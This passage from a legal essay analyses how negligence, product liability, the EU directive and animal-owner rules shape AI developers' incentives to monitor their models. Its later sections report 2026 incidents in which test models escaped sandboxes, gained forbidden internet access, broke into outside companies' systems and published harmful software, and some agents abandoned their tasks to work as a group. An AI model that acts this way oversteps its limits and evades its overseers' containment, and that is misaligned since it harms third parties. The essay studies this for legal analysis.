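Keeping fewer records carries legal risks. A developer that deleted chats quickly would lose the evidence it needs for a defence like the one in *Raine*. It would also have to stop deleting relevant chats once it could reasonably expect a lawsuit, or a judge might penalise it. In a copyright case in New York, news organisations have asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence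 In NYT Copyright Fight*. This is only an accusation, but it shows how deletion can lead to a second dispute. A short retention period is much easier to defend if a company adopts it for privacy reasons and applies it to everybody before any harm occurs.

### After Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI has responded publicly by promising more monitoring and reporting. In her letter, O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She also committed OpenAI to giving the Canadian police a direct contact, improving its detection of banned users who return, and periodically checking how sensitive its automated systems are to signs of violence.

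The most important change is that OpenAI's test for telling the police is now flexible enough to cover a user who has not discussed the details of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today. The policy doesn't require an identifiable victim, so on this point it is stricter for OpenAI's reviewers than California law would be for a therapist.

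When the test changed is unclear. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts began "several months" before her letter, which suggests that it started before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer. The date could matter in court because US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, since doing so could discourage defendants from making improvements. If OpenAI relaxed its test before 10 February, that protection does not apply, and the families can ask why nobody reviewed the old flags again.

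Canada's AI minister said afterwards that OpenAI would re-examine the users it had earlier decided not to report, and would report any who met the new standard. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. A second review could find another dangerous user in time. But it would also create a second set of notes on every user the reviewers again decided not to report, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

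The letter gives no staffing figures and does not mention how long OpenAI keeps chats. Anthropic's decision to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models also points towards more monitoring, although the reason was jailbreaking, not a lawsuit. These announcements are limited evidence about incentives, because a company that wanted to monitor less could make its classifiers less sensitive or send fewer flags to reviewers, and would have no reason to announce it. OpenAI also made its commitments after a summons from Canadian ministers, not because of a court. One of the ministers had warned that the government would regulate if the company did not change. A smaller developer under less political pressure may give more weight to its lawyers' advice.

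### The price of reporting more people

When a developer lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police, it reports more harmless people. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 users a year for violent talk, and ten of them will attack somebody. With a strict test, it reports 50 users, including three of the ten. With a looser test, it reports 2,000, including eight. The looser test catches five more attackers but reports 1,945 more harmless people, or about 390 for each extra attacker. Some will be novelists or teenagers in a bad mood, and the police may come to their homes.

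A duty to warn makes the developer pay when it misses an attacker. Unless the people it wrongly reports can also sue, it will tend to report too many, because it pays nothing for the harm to them. In the table, reporting makes society $0.8m better off than not monitoring, but that figure excludes this harm. After the shooting, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that Canada should ask AI companies to be more open about their practices before asking them to report more. Openness would at least let outsiders see how many people a given threshold affects.

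Some users object to the review itself. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two of them filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If such suits succeed, they will raise the cost of monitoring (c) for every developer that employs human reviewers, even one that never misses a threat.

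Reporting may also partly defeat its purpose. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared that patients who expected their therapists to warn others would stop confiding in them, and that violence would increase because fewer dangerous people would get treatment. Chatbot users can react the same way, and more easily, by switching to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no reviewer will see what they write and no developer can add a helpline number to the answer.

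## Product liability: defects, updates and warnings after release

Adam Raine's parents also claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. In February 2026, the California Superior Court agreed to handle their suit together with eleven others, according to the National Law Review. The order is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

A defect claim concerns the product rather than the people who made it, so in principle a plaintiff can win without showing what anyone at a developer such as OpenAI knew. If that held in practice, what a developer learned from its own logs would mostly stop adding to its liability. But much of product liability depends on what the seller should have known, and the rest may not depend on monitoring at all.

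### Three kinds of defect

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. Suppose the brakes fail on a courier company's van and it hits a cyclist.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a brake pipe that a worker left loose on this one van.
- A design defect affects every van of that type. The brakes may overheat on long hills, for example, although a better design was available.
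- A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger, such as brakes that work only if the van carries less than a tonne.

Liability for manufacturing defects is truly strict, since the maker pays however carefully it inspected the product. But this part of the law fits AI worst. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so there is rarely one bad copy among good ones. There is also no blueprint to compare the parameters with, because training finds them by automated trial and error, as Ramakrishnan points out. This weakens the argument that a model departs from its intended design whenever it breaks its developer's written rules.

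The risk-benefit test, one of two tests courts use for design defects, resembles Judge Hand's test for negligence, but California unusually shifts part of the burden of proof to the defendant. Under the state's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made or distributed the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design would have cost. The Restatement (Third) of Torts instead expects the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

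Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Raine's parents rely on this test. It suits their case, because few customers expect a chatbot to coach a teenager towards suicide. The test works badly for bystanders. Ramakrishnan cites a suit against the maker of a fertilizer that a criminal had turned into a bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, pensioners defrauded by a swindler who used a model could lose a suit against its developer, because the model worked as its user expected.

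Ramakrishnan considers the risk-benefit test and the rules on warnings close to negligence. The other rules are stricter, but in his view they mostly treat a strong suspicion of carelessness as conclusive.

A rule that ignores how carefully the developer monitored still gives it some reason to monitor, because fewer harms mean fewer claims. In the worked example, $1m of monitoring reduces expected harm from $4m to $2m. If victims trace every harm and prove a defect equally often whether or not the developer monitors, monitoring saves the developer money only if victims win more than half their cases. If monitoring records instead raise the victims' success rate from 50% to 70%, the developer expects to spend $2m without monitoring and $2.4m with it ($1m on monitoring and $1.4m on damages).

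California's instruction could reverse this result, because the developer needs evidence of the product's benefits and of how rarely it causes harm. If the developer lost 70% of cases without monitoring records and 50% with them, it would expect to spend $2.8m without monitoring and $2m with it.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability applies only if the model, or the service built on it, counts as a product. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product.

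In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims continue. Because courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, she treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, lacked reporting mechanisms and gave its characters human mannerisms. Those are design choices, much like the layout of a driver's app that a Florida court had earlier treated as a product after a Lyft driver hit somebody.

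Some monitoring tools count as part of the product. An app without a button for reporting disturbing conversations is missing a feature, and arguably so is one without a self-harm classifier. An employee's decision about a flagged conversation is harder to describe as a feature.

The ruling also shows that a company's knowledge can still be at issue when a plaintiff brings a product claim. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge. Conway found the accusation plausible partly because Google employees had allegedly researched the dangers of its LaMDA model, on which Garcia says the app was built. In the earlier cases she contrasted, a bank that merely disregarded red flags on a customer's account did not have actual knowledge, but a bank whose investigator had examined the accounts and found unusual activity plausibly did. A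 cautious lawyer could read that contrast as a reason not to investigate.

Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.

It is uncertain how far other courts will follow *Garcia*. Conway was ruling on unproven allegations, and the National Law Review notes that the defendants failed to get permission for an early appeal in July 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the decision as part of a trend that began with suits against social media companies. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that interim victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

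Judges in California have disagreed in the social media cases. In 2023 a federal judge allowed product claims about particular design features, while a state judge held that social media platforms were not products under California law but let negligence claims continue. The ChatGPT suits in San Francisco are in state court, so OpenAI can cite the state ruling, which is less favourable to plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan describes the status of AI models as unsettled.

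Developers are contesting whether product liability applies to chatbots. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued more narrowly in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Florida's attorney general took the opposite view in June and sued OpenAI over what the state calls a dangerous product, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Congress could settle the question by statute.

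English law has a similar gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and it is doubtful whether software supplied over the internet qualifies.

### Warnings, recalls and repairs

Courts traditionally judge a product by its condition when it left the seller's control. This makes sense for a van that leaves the factory and never comes back. But a developer that hosts a model keeps control of it after release, and monitoring will produce most of its information then. Three rules govern what a seller does with such information.

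Under Section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would. This duty arises only if the seller knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort of warning them. Not every state recognises this duty.

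These conditions protect the maker of a lathe that has changed hands four times since 1985, but they give little protection to OpenAI, which can quickly show a message to every user. An open-weight developer is more like the lathe maker, because it may not know who has its model.

The duty to warn after sale covers dangers that a seller "reasonably should know" about, so a developer's incentive to monitor depends on how much investigation that standard requires. The Restatement's commentary accepts that constantly monitoring products in the field usually costs too much for the law to require it. But a seller may have to investigate once it has grounds to suspect a new danger, especially a grave one. The duty therefore gives a developer a good reason to follow up complaints but a weaker reason to search logs for dangers nobody has reported. Courts have long required more of drug makers, which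 must keep testing and monitoring their products after sale. Plaintiffs could argue for the same treatment of chatbots, since a developer that already stores its traffic can search it far more cheaply than a drug company can follow its patients.

The victim must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Such claims are hard to prove, but Ramakrishnan notes that many courts presume people would have heeded a proper warning.

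**The duty to recall.** Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable only for carelessness in carrying out a recall that it began voluntarily or that a government order required under a statute or regulation. Without such an order, a company that finds a fault and does not recall the product breaches no duty under this section, though it may still have to issue a warning. The section therefore gives companies no reason to look for faults, and it creates a small risk of liability for those that start a recall voluntarily.

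Whether a developer has a duty to recall may not matter much for a hosted model. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw and keeps offering the model, a plaintiff who signs up afterward can argue that the developer distributed a defective product, without relying on a duty to recall. The question matters more for published parameters, which the developer cannot recall.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which could matter in the Tumbler Ridge suits, bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. If OpenAI adds a safeguard in June, a user whom ChatGPT harmed in May can't cite the safeguard as proof that the May version was defective.

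But Rule 407 protects repairs more than the investigations that lead to them. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover a manufacturer's analysis of an accident, even though the analysis led to improvements. Other courts have read the rule more broadly. Under the narrower reading, a jury could see the staff memo that identified a model's flaw but not hear about the update that removed it.

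The protection also does not cover fixes made before the plaintiff's injury, so if a developer updates a model every month, later victims can cite many earlier improvements. A plaintiff can also use a fix made after the injury to prove control, if the defendant disputes it. A developer that denied controlling its deployed model would therefore invite evidence of every patch it had released.

The ChatGPT suits in state court will follow California's rules rather than the federal ones. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. It reasoned that a mass producer would not skip an improvement, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one trial. That argument is quite persuasive for AI, where one update can protect millions of users, but it is weaker if the developer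 already faces dozens of suits over the old version and expects few over the new one.

### When the carelessness is outside the product

Suppose a court decides that ChatGPT is a product. An automated system flags a user who is planning an attack, and a tired reviewer closes the case without reading it. Ramakrishnan argues that there may be no product defect here, because the chatbot might be as safe as anyone could make it and no alternative design would have prevented the reviewer's mistake.

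He makes a similar argument about software that does the monitoring. Suppose a developer uses a separate model to check the output of all its chatbots for misuse. The monitor runs on its own hardware, reports only to staff, and misses a cyberattack on a power station. Product liability would not cover this failure, because it applies only to products that somebody has sold or distributed, and the developer has never sold the monitor. If the monitor could interrupt a chatbot directly, a court might call it a component of the chatbot, and its failure could then be a product defect. The developer's liability would depend on how its engineers had connected the two systems, which has little to do with how carefully it monitored the chatbots. The requirement of a sale or distribution also excludes models that a developer uses only internally.

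A jury deciding a negligence claim can consider a developer's classifiers together with the reviewers who act on what they flag. A jury asked only whether the design was defective would have to judge the classifiers without considering the reviewers.

Victims in many states can sue for negligence as well as a design defect. Ramakrishnan doubts that this solves the problem, because the same jury hears both claims and courts often do not let it reach different verdicts on them. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. That ruling concerned careless design, so it should not bar a claim about careless monitoring, such as the one involving the tired reviewer. But jurors who have just decided that the chatbot was safe may be less inclined to examine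 what happened in the review team.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University and probably the best-known advocate of product liability for AI, sees fewer difficulties. Ramakrishnan quotes her view that plaintiffs can support a product claim by citing developers' choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey uses medical products as her example. US regulators approve many of them before sale, and later lawsuits help reveal dangers that regulators missed. She argues that product liability can also handle systems that learn and change, and that information from the courts can improve regulation.

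Ramakrishnan accepts that a plaintiff can cite a developer's choices, but thinks a design instruction will give them the wrong weight. If a developer did too little testing to discover a model's bad tendencies, asking about "an alternative design" addresses the testing only indirectly.

Sharkey's approach handles automated safeguards better than he allows. A chatbot with a self-harm classifier is a plausible alternative design to one without it, and a jury can compare their costs and benefits. She could also define the product as the whole service that customers pay for, including its safety systems, which would cover the separate monitor. Neither argument covers the human reviewer. If product liability were the only rule, a developer would have a reason to spend its safety budget on classifiers rather than people, even where people would catch more.

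Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for models that do something egregious, such as confirming a user's psychotic delusions, but he thinks product liability can only supplement negligence.

### The EU's revised directive

EU legislation has settled several questions that are still disputed in US courts. The revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. If a bank builds a chatbot on a developer's model, someone harmed by the chatbot may be able to sue both the bank and the developer, the latter as the maker of a defective component.

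A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ramakrishnan notes that the EU's earlier directive already referred to "a person" rather than a consumer, wording that suits bystanders better than the American test does. The new directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses, so the swindled pensioners would need another kind of claim.

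Bad advice may still fall outside product liability, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that incorrect advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper defective. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it had a painful reaction. It is not obvious who would win if a chatbot gave the same advice. The developer would compare the chatbot to the newspaper, and the injured user would argue that the software had malfunctioned.

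The directive departs most from the traditional rule in how it treats defects that arise after release. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the product was still within its control and the defect came from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that can supply updates has control, even if it doesn't supply them. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a developer that could have fixed a model and didn't may have to pay for the harm.

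A maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the maker knew. The relevant period continues after release while the maker still controls the product. A developer that ignores published research about a new way to jailbreak its model will therefore find the defence hard to use. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

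The directive's rules on evidence do less to encourage monitoring. A victim with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This penalises a company that hides its logs but not one that never kept any, because the duty covers only evidence the company has.

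Other presumptions reduce the advantage of having no records. A court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, a rule that resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence law. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so if a law required developers to monitor, failing to do so could trigger the presumption. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect was likely. The developer can rebut each presumption, and good records would help it do so.

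EU courts may also consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, although a recall creates no presumption of defect. This is almost the opposite of Rule 407, and by itself it gives a developer some reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model. Liability for missing safety updates gives the developer a stronger reason not to hesitate.

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because a directive does not bind companies directly. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, a victim there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private developer, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Models released before that deadline stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules. Since developers replace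 their leading models every few months, the old rules will soon matter little for the latest models.

### Keeping control or giving it up

If a developer is liable for missing updates only while it can supply them, it can reduce its liability either by maintaining the model or by making itself unable to update it.

Suppose a flaw present at release has a 2% chance of causing $100m of harm, and a danger that arises later adds another 2%. Maintenance, meaning monitoring for new dangers and sending updates, costs $0.5m and cuts the later risk to 0.5%. Suppose also that victims trace every harm and the developer pays for all harm the law attributes to it.

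| Developer's choice | Developer's cost | Society's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps control and maintains the model | $3m | $3m |
| Keeps control but does no maintenance | $4m | $4m |
| Gives up control at release | $2m | $4m |

A developer that keeps control will maintain the model, as the directive's drafters presumably wanted. But the developer would save another $1m by giving up control, and society would then lose the benefit of maintenance.

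For most large developers, that saving would be trivial compared with the value of controlling their models. OpenAI charges for access to models on its own servers and keeps their parameters from competitors. It seems very unlikely to abandon that business to avoid liability for updates. A company that earns little from control, such as one selling a small model built into a toy, has more reason to give it up. It could ship the toy with no means of updating it, though a court might decide that a toy nobody can update was defective from the start.

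Publishing a model's parameters is a more obvious way to avoid product liability, and it may work in some cases under both EU and US law. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. US product liability law probably excludes it too, although Ramakrishnan thinks the law might cover a company that publishes a model for commercial advantage. He warns against extending the rules further. American law can hold everyone in the chain of distribution liable, so a rule that covered a non-commercial developer might also cover a hobbyist who built a free app with the developer's model.

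A commercial developer that publishes a model's parameters in Europe may not escape liability entirely. It can still post a corrected version, which arguably means it can supply updates. Once it has done so, it is no longer at fault if someone keeps using the old version. That would give it a reason to keep looking for flaws even in a model whose use it cannot monitor.

Developers can also try to shift responsibility to customers. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that US companies use contracts to limit their liability and to make users supervise AI they do not understand. If something goes wrong, the company can blame human error. The EU directive does not let a contract exclude liability to the victim, but a court can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault.

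The difference matters for zero data retention contracts. Under a rule that depends on knowledge, a developer that agrees not to read a bank's traffic can argue that it didn't know about a danger. Under the EU directive, the developer is still in control because it can update the model, so it may have to pay for harm from a danger it would have found in the bank's logs. It would then want the bank to report problems promptly, or at least to pay more for zero data retention.

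## Animal owners' liability: known dangers, wild species and escapes

Product liability applies only when someone has sold or distributed a product, so it may not cover harm done by a model that is still in testing. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. OpenAI's position is more like that of an escaped animal's owner than that of a seller.

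Judges have been deciding for centuries who pays when animals cause harm. The owner's knowledge determines liability for some animals but is irrelevant for others, so animal law is useful for comparing how the two rules affect an owner's willingness to investigate.

### Tigers and dogs

In the US, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. A zoo is therefore liable if its tiger escapes and mauls a jogger, even if the gate was properly locked. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure somebody unless restrained. A tiger meets both conditions, but a tortoise does not qualify because it is unlikely to injure anyone.

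The scienter rule makes the owner of a domestic animal strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that the animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category. The harm must also result from that tendency. If a man knows that his dog bites strangers, he is strictly liable when it bites the postman, but not when it runs between the postman's legs and trips him.

In the Restatement's usage, an owner has "reason to know" something if a reasonable person would infer it from the information the owner already has. The owner has no duty to find out more. This standard is usually less demanding than the constructive knowledge ("should have known") test that courts use in negligent supervision cases, although some states, including New York, apply that test to dogs as well.

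Section 2 of England's Animals Act 1971 has a similar structure. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it does. For other species, the victim must show that the animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or that any such damage was likely to be severe. That likelihood or severity must result from a characteristic that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, must have known about the characteristic.

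The House of Lords decided *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) on the words "particular circumstances". Something frightened three horses at night, and they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. Horses don't normally bolt, but any horse may do so in a panic, and the owners knew this. Although the owners had not been careless, the House held them liable by three votes to two. An AI model that behaves well in ordinary use but breaks rules when given an impossible task would raise much the same question.

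### No free bite

Even where the scienter rule applies, an owner can be liable for a dog's first bite, because the owner can learn about its temper before it bites anybody, so the common belief that the law gives every dog one free bite is misleading. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), a dog bit a postal worker in New York, and its owners said they had no idea it was dangerous. But other postal workers had seen it behave aggressively at the house, and the state's highest court held that a jury could find the owners should have known.

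A victim can usually sue for negligence too, for example if the owner left a gate open. New York had barred such claims for almost twenty years, but the court restored them in the same case.

More than half of US states have also passed dog-bite statutes that make an owner liable for a first bite whatever the owner knew. California's statute protects anyone bitten in a public place or while lawfully on private property. It covers only bites, so a cyclist knocked off her bicycle by a dog has to rely on the older rules.

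### Why an owner might not want to know

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its new model has a dangerous tendency. A model with the tendency has a 20% chance of causing $100m of harm. A $0.1m test would show whether the model has the tendency. If it does, better containment would cost $3m and cut the chance of harm to 5%.

| Rule | Developer's cost without the test | Developer's cost with the test |
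|---|---|---|
| Wild-animal rule | $2m | $0.9m |
| Scienter rule | $0 | $0.9m |

If victims trace every harm, the first row is also society's cost. Under the wild-animal rule, the developer therefore runs the test and pays for containment if the model needs it. Under the scienter rule, a developer that has had no other warning owes nothing if it doesn't test. Here the test gives the developer the knowledge that makes it liable, whereas monitoring in the earlier example helped victims prove what the developer already knew.

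A negligence claim would reduce this advantage. If victims could sue over a careless failure to test, and won more than 45% of such cases, testing would be cheaper than not testing. A statute like California's would have the same effect as the wild-animal rule. In the online debate *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant cited AI companies' reluctance to gather evidence of risk as a reason to make them liable without fault.

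Under both animal rules, though, liability falls on whoever owns or possesses the animal. Someone who sells a tiger to a collector is not normally its keeper when it escapes a year later. By analogy, a developer that publishes a model's parameters could argue that each person who downloads them is the keeper of a separate copy. If that argument succeeded, the wild-animal rule, like employer liability, would give a developer a reason to publish its models.

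### When a developer publishes its model's bad habits

AI developers, unlike most dog owners, often publish reports on behavior. These "system cards" describe how a new model behaved in tests. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several break-ins by Claude models mentions two findings from earlier cards. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials.

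Under the scienter rule, findings like these could help show that a developer knew of a danger, as an animal's growl can for its owner. If Fable 5 fixed prices for a real business, the victims could cite the system card to show that Anthropic knew of the tendency. They could not use it if the model libelled them instead, because the harm has to match the known tendency.

A developer knows of a danger once its staff have read the test results, though publishing them makes that knowledge easier to prove. Since plaintiffs in US suits can usually demand internal documents, keeping the results secret may gain the developer little. Not running the test would be legally safer. Publication may even help the developer, because deployers who read the warning can take precautions.

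A developer might also argue that the tendency is not abnormal. If its rivals' system cards report similar behaviour, reckless pursuit of a task may be normal for an AI model. The traditional American rule does not make a farmer strictly liable for harm a bull causes by behaving as bulls normally do, and the usual justification is that farming needs bulls. The more developers report such behaviour, the stronger this defence becomes for each of them. The defence is risky, however, because the victim can reply that if AI models normally behave dangerously, they are a dangerous category and the wild-animal rule should apply to all of them.

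### What species is a language model?

In an English case from 1957, *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus*, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. If courts treated AI the same way, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its model was unusually safe.

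An AI model's species is much harder to define than an animal's. A court could treat the species as all language models, all models that are good at hacking, or a single model running without its safeguards. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, mostly without injury, which makes them look domesticated. But if a developer switches off the safeguards and tells the same model to break into a computer, the comparison with a tiger becomes more reasonable.

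In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm should come under different rules, including negligence, product liability and strict liability. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes applying the standard for lion tamers to every AI harm. For the species question, this suggests classifying a model by its use, which seems more sensible than giving one answer for all models and could encourage monitoring. A developer that sells a general-purpose model doesn't know how its customers will use it. If it were strictly liable for dangerous uses whether or not it knew about them, it would have a good reason to monitor what customers do with the model.

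Cofone (2018) would start from the system's characteristics instead. He places robots and AI agents on a continuum between tools and people, according to how much of their behaviour emerges without being programmed, whether they have a physical body, and how much people respond to them as social beings. A chatbot and a robot lawnmower would be at different points on this continuum, and the law could choose a different analogy for each.

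Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, discusses a 2009 proposal by Schaerer and colleagues to make a robot's owner liable for "the negligent supervision of that machine", as the owner of a domestic animal would be. This is a negligence rule, and it does not require the robot to have caused harm before. In a follow-up, Schaerer and colleagues distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous ones, as they do for some dogs.

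Danaher also discusses criticism from Johnson and Verdicchio, who agree that somebody should be liable for robots but think animals are the wrong model. They argue that a dog's owner trains a natural creature, whereas people build the whole robot, understand its circuits completely and write its software. They would treat robots as manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable.

Danaher replies that nobody fully understands a complex robot, since teams build it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque. He adds that biologists have mapped the nervous system of a small worm without becoming responsible for what worms do. AI progress since 2018 has strengthened this reply, because developers now train models whose parameters nobody wrote by hand. But Johnson and Verdicchio are right that a developer has more influence over its product than an ordinary dog owner has over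 a dog, since the developer is at least the breeder as well as the keeper.

The argument about control is more relevant to monitoring. Danaher describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by radio, using electrodes in its brain. The law doesn't require farmers to control bulls this way, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. That objection doesn't apply to AI models unless they have interests that deserve similar protection. A court could therefore expect a developer to monitor and restrain its model far more closely than a farmer could humanely restrain a bull.

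### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face discovered an attack by an autonomous AI agent before it knew whose agent it was. On 16 July it announced that it had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to investigate. On 20 July they connected OpenAI's models to the attack, and the company announced this the next day.

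OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed its tests.

Under the scienter rule, that team's observation might count as the first warning of a dangerous tendency. The English Act would be particularly awkward for a company in this position, because it treats the knowledge of an employee in charge of an animal as the keeper's. OpenAI could answer that the team had not been in charge of the models that later attacked Hugging Face, or that unauthorised internet access is a much milder tendency than breaking into another company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that, the day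 before OpenAI admitted responsibility, it had described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. That escape may be another warning, but what it proves depends on when OpenAI's staff learned of it.

Anthropic searched for cases of its own and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed this on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

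The test instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done.

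Meta and Google have confirmed break-ins by their models during tests too, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

These incidents show a limitation of the wild-animal rule. Owners gain nothing by not knowing how dangerous an animal is, but the victim still has to find the owner. A tiger's owner is easy to find because few people keep tigers. Hugging Face had no such clue, and it might have waited much longer to learn who was responsible if OpenAI had kept no records. Anthropic's search could not undo past break-ins, and its legal effect was to identify people who might sue. The search also showed the company what to fix, but a developer that cared only about its liability might not have searched. Anthropic's decision to do so suggests that reputation, outside scrutiny or a real concern for safety can outweigh the legal risk.

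The tests also gave Anthropic more precise knowledge of the tendency. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that simulated results may not predict real-world behaviour. Still, it would now struggle to deny knowing about the tendency if one of the newer models did something similar. Anthropic also used the tests to check whether its newer monitoring would have caught the incidents, a practical benefit that partly offsets this disadvantage.

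### One break-in under four rules

Employer liability might cover a break-in if a court treated a model as an employee. The Claude models were trying to complete the exercises they had been given, which would help bring the break-ins within the scope of their "employment". OpenAI reported that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and worked for the group instead, so it could argue that those agents were no longer doing their jobs, like an employee pursuing his own business.

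| Rule | What the victim would have to establish | What the developer's records might prove |
|---|---|---|
| Employer liability | The model counts as an employee and did wrong while doing its task | That the developer controlled the model, and what the task was |
| Product liability | Somebody had sold or distributed the model, which is doubtful in a test | Little, if the rule does not apply |
| Negligent supervision | The developer ran the test carelessly | Either ignored warnings or sensible precautions |
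| Animal owners' liability, domestic | The developer knew of the dangerous tendency | That it knew |
| Animal owners' liability, wild | The model belongs to a dangerous category | Whose model it was |

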